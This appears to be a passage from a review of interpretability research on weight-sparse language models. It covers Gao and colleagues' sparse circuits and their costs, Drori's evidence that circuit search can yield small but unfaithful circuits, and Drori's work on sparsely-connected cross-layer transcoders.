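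The bracket circuit offers a good test of whether such explanations are true, because the explanation found in its weights predicts an error on new inputs. The circuit decides whether a list is inside another list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete sparse model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability.

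### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. One reason is that current hardware is much faster at dense calculations. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its more flexible units, which could skip a sparse model's zeros. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, which rules out training a leading model this way.

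Making a model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both its loss and its circuits. Setting more weights to zero without changing the total number shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse. The researchers could not yet keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and looking in them for patterns that larger models might share.

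A sparse model's weights describe that model exactly, but people usually want to understand ordinary, dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other at every block. They then changed the sparse model's value for the kind of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar change to a value that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These experiments suggest that the two models share some variables, but they don't show that the dense model's weights compute those variables in the same way.

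Sparsity reduces the number of connections more than the other methods do, and it helps with contextualisation, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's short descriptions of single weights showed. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* adds that the interactions in a weight-sparse model are certain to be sparse and free of interference weights. This holds only to the extent that each unit has one meaning. If one coordinate of the stream carries two concepts, it connects every neuron that writes the first with every neuron that reads the second. Gao and colleagues report that in more complex tasks some concepts are still spread over several units that also do other work.

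### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

The evidence for sparse training depends on the circuits, and the procedure that finds them has a serious weakness. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori trained small two-layer models on children's stories and repeated the main experiment. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than dense ones on two tasks that involve pronouns. On a third task, distinguishing questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

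Drori then ran the search on a nonsensical task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to output "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. No model would have learned this rule, but the search found a circuit of about 30 units that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 units. So a small circuit that performs a task isn't evidence that the model performs the task that way, or at all.

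Units also changed their function. In one circuit, a unit was negative for female names, while in the intact model the same unit was positive for male names. In another, the intact model's attention head attended to the name in the sentence, but in the circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because it kept only values that are almost zero except at names, but as an explanation it left out an important step of the original computation, which was attending to the name.

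The most worrying result is that many circuits failed on new inputs. The search used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". A circuit could therefore succeed by using the gender of the first name, which is correct, or the opposite of the second name's gender, which is wrong. The intact model must have used mainly the correct rule, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both people had the same gender. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs met the target on the original sentences. Many of those circuits used the wrong rule and failed almost completely when the genders matched.

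Two of Drori's choices may have made the circuits less faithful. Drori set removed units to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been better, even though the circuit for the simple pronoun task would have needed about 100 more units. Drori also let the model's normalisation magnify whatever remains when removing units shrinks the residual stream. Preventing this made the circuits larger, and their answers on new sentences improved in one model but worsened in another.

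Drori attributes the problem to the search rather than to sparse training. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit from the full model ruins the model's performance on the task, and they acknowledge that fixing the other units at their average values is an imperfect test. Their correct prediction about long lists supports their account of that particular circuit. The 16-fold difference in size is harder to rely on until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter test.

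A developer of parameter decomposition recognised the problem in a comment on the post. Someone who is free to remove many units completely from a large network can choose units whose effects cancel, and so get almost any result from the few that remain. The six subcomponents that predicted "her" failed for the same reason. The developer recommends letting an adversary choose which of the unneeded units to remove, but making it use the same choice for a whole batch of texts so that it can't exploit noise on individual inputs. The developer also suspects, but hasn't checked, that recent circuits made of neurons have the same weakness.

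### Pruning the connections between features

Drori has also tried to make connections sparse without retraining the model. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, the units are the features of transcoders and of sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs. Every virtual weight between two features has an on/off switch whose setting is the same for all inputs. Training adjusts the switches together with the features and penalises each connection that stays on.

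The method has to compute each feature in two ways, once from the model's real activations and once from only the contributions of the earlier features connected to it. Training encourages the two results to match, because otherwise the sparsely connected version could reproduce the activations through a different computation.

Unlike co-activation scores such as TWERA, the switches can preserve a connection through which one feature stops another from firing, because turning that connection off causes an error that training can correct.

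The first results, on the six-layer model Pythia-70m, were modest. Many features and connections made sense, and the features reproduced the activations better when more connections stayed on. But errors built up from layer to layer even with every connection on, and many features stopped responding to anything during training. Drori doubts that the connections were more informative than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary transcoder, and expects a clear benefit only for features with fewer than about 20 inputs.

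One feature that responds to capitalised words after "of" had 169 inputs, most of which respond to "of" in different contexts. A single "of" feature would have been a better input, but no switch can merge features that the dictionary has split. The replacement also uses the original model's attention patterns, so it doesn't explain where the heads attend.

Storing the switches is also a problem, because their number grows with the square of the number of features. The 18-layer model's 10 million transcoder features would need about 47 trillion switches. Drori suggests keeping only 1,000 candidate connections for each feature, chosen by how often features occur together, which would reduce the number to about 10 billion. But if one feature successfully inhibits another, the two may rarely occur together, so this method could discard their connection before the switches could preserve it.
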